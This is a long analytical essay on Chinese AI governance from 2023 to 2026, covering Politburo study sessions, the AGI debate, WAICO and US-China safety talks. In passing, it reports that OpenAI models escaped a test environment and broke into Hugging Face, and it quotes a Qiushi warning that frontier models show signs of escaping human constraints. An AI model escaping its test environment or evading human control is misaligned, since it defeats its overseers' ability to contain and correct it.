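The author found the choice of lecturers encouraging. Gao co-authored a 2021 paper on countering the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology has caused disasters before. The author compared the experts Xi chose to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field who warn of catastrophe, rather than to Yann LeCun, who plays down such warnings.

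The evidence for this is thin. Gao's paper came out three years after he lectured, so it can't have been the reason for choosing him. Zheng's main field is computer vision, and Concordia AI noted that he rarely discusses large models in public. Helen Toner concluded from his selection that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest developments. The essay's profile of Zheng also gives several other reasons to pick him, including his work on robotics, his role in training AI students and his calls to combine basic research with applications. He also lists giving machines self-awareness and emotions among the field's great challenges, a goal that many people worried about AI would rather nobody pursued.

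### Is China racing towards AGI?

ChinaTalk had raised this question on 2 April 2025 in *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". According to the essay on the study session, the session left the question open. Xi did not emphasise AGI, and the focus on applications ruled out a single technological goal. But he also wanted national planning of computing power and more data sharing, which a push for AGI would probably need.

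Both clues are weak evidence. Hospitals and factories that adopt AI also need computing power and data. As Toner pointed out, the readout doesn't mention large language models either, even though the CAC had been regulating them for two years. The omission of AGI therefore doesn't show that the leaders weren't interested in it.

The other contributors to DigiChina's forum were similarly divided. Loke thought China believed it could win the contest with the United States through adoption, without racing to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

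In a 2026 ChinaTalk guest post, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quoted the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which tells the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI and lists this separately from general-purpose large models. Qian called Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's executive summary omits AGI and most official targets concern practical uses.

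Qian also cited Zheng's lecture as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's top leaders. Zheng holds that AGI must sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and adjust its behavior, not just process data. But if officials shape these lectures as closely as the earlier essay describes, Zheng may have been repeating the leadership's ideas as much as supplying new ones.

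### What followed

The anonymous author cautioned that the session might not signal any change of policy, and that whether the leaders were serious about risk would be "decided by actions, not words". To the author, the China AI Safety and Development Association seemed to be mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners, and the party's call in July 2024 for a system of AI safety supervision had produced nothing substantial.

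At the next study session to touch on AI, on 28 November 2025, the Politburo heard a law professor, Shi Jianzhong, speak on governing online content. According to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), Xi said that AI brought new challenges for this work but also "supporting conditions". CSET concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help to party control of the internet than as a threat to it. The readout does not include the April formula about monitoring and emergencies. The content security standard for chatbots, which had taken effect earlier that month, still lacked the warning about extreme risks that its drafters had removed in 2024.

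Official language became much more explicit in 2026. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's theory journal, said more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi also spoke that month of preventing loss of control.

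The journal itself went further in November. An essay signed Qing Yuan, which the Qiushi website excerpted as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Xi had named no risks in April 2025. But the warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and American export controls. For international cooperation, Qing Yuan recommended starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and public health.

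Progress on legislation has been slower. Xi called for faster work on AI laws in April 2025, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) described the same intention in July 2026. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, repeated the promise on 3 November 2026. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), Wang spoke of safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems and disclosure of incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under looser rules. The next day Caixin noted that China still had no unified national AI law. On 6 November the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law and 14 others, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those passed.

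Some measures go beyond speeches. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Richard Chen (2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to test models, with data leaks and invented answers among the concerns. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) described as a set of principles.

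The courts have been more concrete. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, described a Supreme People's Court opinion on harm caused by AI. For generative AI software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as systems become more autonomous. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, whereas Xi had asked for systems that spot dangers early.

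In September 2026, nearly 17 months after the study session, state security minister Chen Yixin was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Qing Yuan's November essay repeated Xi's formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, as something China and other countries should work to build.

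## China's global AI governance proposals, 2023–2026

By the time of the April 2025 study session, China had been promoting principles for AI abroad for a year and a half. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Sihao Huang, in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for ChinaTalk, found three priorities in it: access to AI, national sovereignty and security. (Huang was then a doctoral student at Oxford, and is not the Huang whose team translated the draft rules of April 2023.)

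Access and sovereignty had already come up in Chinese statements at the UN. Huang thought these earlier statements mostly served to present China as a responsible developer. In 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, which Huang noted would have banned China's own practices. In November 2022 the Foreign Ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva. Parts of it could have come from an American organisation, but it also argued for regulation suited to "national conditions" and denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". Ambassador Zhang Jun repeated both points at the UN Security Council in July 2023, accusing "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. Huang took this as a reference to American chip controls.

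The Initiative turned these complaints into principles. The official English text, the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), says that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and that the technology should be available to the public "under open-source terms". China also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Huang thought this language was meant to appeal to developing countries and to push back against American restrictions at a time when China was falling behind on the most advanced systems. ChinaTalk's editors found the call for open source "particularly awkward" after the Hugging Face block.

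Under the text's sovereignty provisions, anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws, and no one should use AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. Huang connected this to the worries about losing control that Chinese policymakers had expressed after ChatGPT's release, and expected sovereignty and non-interference to become central to China's AI diplomacy.

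Huang called the timing "striking". The UK AI Safety Summit was two weeks away, and the G7 countries were about to resume their own AI talks, the Hiroshima process. In August Xi had also proposed an AI study group for BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. Beijing preferred to discuss a governing institution within the UN. Huang pointed out that developing countries have far more say there than in the G7.

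### "Safety", "security" and the case for cooperation

Only the third priority, security, gave Huang some hope. Huang noticed that the official English version used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety"; both words translate anquan. This change, along with what Huang saw as a move away from ethics language, could mean that China was turning to more practical concerns.

Huang was right that the word "safety" appears nowhere in the Initiative's official English text. Huang's conclusion is less well supported, because the Initiative still has a paragraph that begins "We should put ethics first" and others on discrimination and privacy. As with the Politburo readouts, the choice of English word shows little. The 2025 Action Plan uses "safety" again. In one sentence of a speech Xi gave in 2026, the official English version has "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just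 and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety".

The Initiative's content is better evidence for Huang's view. It proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and joint action against misuse by terrorists. Huang compared these ideas with British, American and European proposals. Some of the Initiative's ideas were unclear, and ChinaTalk's editors responded to the phrase "tiered and category-based management" with "whatever that means!" The 2025 plan repeats the idea, again without defining the tiers.

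Huang argued for cooperating with China without assuming its motives were good. Advanced AI could help people design biochemical weapons or run propaganda campaigns, and such harms cross borders. If democracies focused on shared dangers, such as frontier models, they could negotiate with China without compromising on ethics, much as they do on climate and nuclear weapons. Huang also wanted Western countries to offer developing ones "equitable, safe, and structured access to AI". Otherwise those countries might have a voice only in forums where China has undue influence.

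The argument depends on the two sides having the same concerns. China's content security standard for chatbots mostly covers political content and discrimination, so a Chinese official and a British one could both endorse "AI security" while having quite different tests in mind. Huang's narrower proposal to start from named dangers partly avoids this problem.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

China's next large proposal came at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a government-backed annual event in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference on 26 July, days after President Trump announced plans to slash AI regulation. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports Li's warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Geopolitechs (2025) summarised Li's three suggestions as spreading existing AI to everyone, collaborating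 on new breakthroughs and governing the technology jointly.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later described the proposal as "light on logistical and administrative details".

The conference published a 13-point plan the same day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens by calling AI an "international public good", a phrase Xi used at the April study session. Most of the points are about development, covering data centres and computing power, open-source communities, shared datasets, energy and water use, technical standards, and the use of AI in industry and public services.

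Only point 10 is mainly about safety. It proposes risk assessments, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research spending. Point 12, on help for developing countries, also encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Presumably one country would then accept another's test results. Developers might then not have to repeat the same tests in every market, but only if governments first agreed on what to test.

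Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for governance and supports two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The action plan has no deadlines or budget, and it doesn't assign any of the tasks to a particular body.

### How the three priorities changed

Xi spoke in person at WAIC for the first time on 17 July 2026. The table compares the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), with the two earlier documents.

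| Subject | Global Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | "truly accessing and utilizing AI" | "bridge the AI and digital divides" |
| Barriers | Against "unilateral coercive measures" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Against "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Sovereignty | "respect other countries' national sovereignty" | "respecting national sovereignty" | Not mentioned; protects the "uniqueness of cultures" |
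| Security | AI "always remains under human control" | "risk testing and evaluation system" | "forestall loss of control" |
| Institutions | Discuss one "within the United Nations framework" | UN as "the main channel" | WAICO founded; "important role" for the UN |
| Obligations | None; a list of suggestions | None; a call to all parties | None for others; pledges by China |

Access became the most concrete of the three. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised to provide 30 countries with a Chinese AI weather-warning system called MAZU, and to develop centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These promises are easy to check but fairly small. The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and Xi promised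 no chips or computing power.

Support for open source remained in all three documents. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought Xi's support was notable because Chinese companies have growing reasons to stop giving their models away. Frontier models are expensive to train, and powerful ones are riskier to release. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS mentioned media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models, though it was unclear whether the motive was safety or a fear of leaking know-how. No retreat from open releases was obvious by December 2026, when the best downloadable model was still Chinese.

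Huang's forecast about sovereignty has held up less well, at least in the wording. Sovereignty had its own paragraph in 2023. The 2025 plan mentions it twice in passing and drops the objections to disinformation and interference, and Xi didn't use the word at all in 2026. The idea survived elsewhere. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, noted that a new CAC initiative on AI agents had a section on "respecting diverse governance models". She doubted that China would apply this consistently, and found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building from its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters.

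The 2025 plan dropped the phrase about human control and the 2023 passages on terrorists and military AI. In 2026, Xi restored the reference to human control and added one to loss of control. Arcesati knew of no earlier time Xi had linked loss of control specifically to AI. But she warned that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It wasn't clear to her that China's leaders shared foreign safety researchers' concern about AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

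The practical proposals developed less than this language did. Xi largely repeated what he had said in April 2025 about monitoring and emergencies. The speech contains nothing as specific as the 2023 idea of testing by risk level or the 2025 idea of recognising each other's assessments.

### The founding of WAICO

Governments signed the agreement establishing WAICO on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), 29 countries became founding members and eight more joined shortly afterwards. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, with a few in Europe. Caixin Global (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. The United States has not joined.

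WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, which fits awkwardly with China's earlier position. In 2023 Beijing wanted to discuss a governing institution within the UN, and in 2025 Li proposed WAICO the same day the Action Plan named the UN as the main channel. WAICO and the UN could still work side by side. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) listed him among the speakers who congratulated the founders. However, that is China's summary, and it merges his remarks with those of three national leaders.

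The organisation's powers are still unclear. Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* described its task as advancing cooperation on how countries develop and use AI, which sounds more like a forum's job than a regulator's. In August SESEC reported that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance. The agreement is the only one of China's proposals that other governments have signed, but it is too early to say what membership will require of them.

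### Influence in developing countries

Many foreign analysts see these efforts chiefly as a contest with the United States for influence. Two months before the launch, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, described China's diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive. Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. Free models help with this, because a country that builds its services on them may come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The Indian think tank MP-IDSA's *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South* found that AI had become an important part of what China offers in bilateral cooperation.

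China's record supports this view. Xi listed the country's contributions since the 2023 Initiative: a UN resolution on building AI capacity, a capacity-building plan, an initiative on applying AI, and the campaign for WAICO. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about safety. Every promise that includes a figure is also for developing countries.

The offer may still be valuable to those countries. Asia Times argued that training and practical cooperation fill a real gap, though it called WAICO "a fairly conventional exercise in great-power technology diplomacy". It credited the training and the cooperation centres to WAICO, but in his speech Xi pledged them on behalf of China and didn't say whether WAICO would run them. Costigan noted that most countries have no frontier lab, so a promise not to leave them out probably means more to them than to Washington.

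Schaefer was not yet convinced that WAICO would matter. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join. If WAICO succeeds, it could become the kind of forum that Huang warned about in 2023, in which developing countries take part but China has most of the leverage.

### Safety and the talks with Washington

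Other analysts took the safety language more seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi put risk second among four main points, whereas leaders had usually left it until near the end. In Lu's view, Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but now that they are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns.

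On this account, China's talk of safety also helps it gain influence, so the two interpretations overlap. Lu didn't claim to know whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic" and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other services run on. But a government can reduce a danger for selfish reasons, and Huang's case for cooperation didn't depend on China having pure motives.

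Talks between Beijing and Washington are a more obvious place to pursue this than WAICO, which does not include the United States, the other country with the most advanced models. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and agreed to a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a reason to talk even if neither side trusts the other, though it could also make Chinese officials more guarded.

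*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described a network of think tanks and universities that was already bringing American and Chinese experts together unofficially to discuss shared dangers. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of the year in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

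Xi then visited Washington. According to China's readout, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters, said the next round would be in November.

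The incident channel is the closest result so far to what Huang recommended. It addresses a specific shared problem without requiring the two governments to agree on values or censorship. Its usefulness will depend on what each side reports and how quickly. It is also unclear who would act on a warning. In the Sinica Podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), the two analysts discussed the unanswered question of which agency in either country is really responsible for AI safety. They also described how treating AI as a security contest diverts resources from the people on both sides who work on trust and safety.

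Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", almost the same words as in the 2023 Initiative. Voice of America reported that month that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would have brought back military AI, a subject missing from China's proposals since 2023, but neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks.
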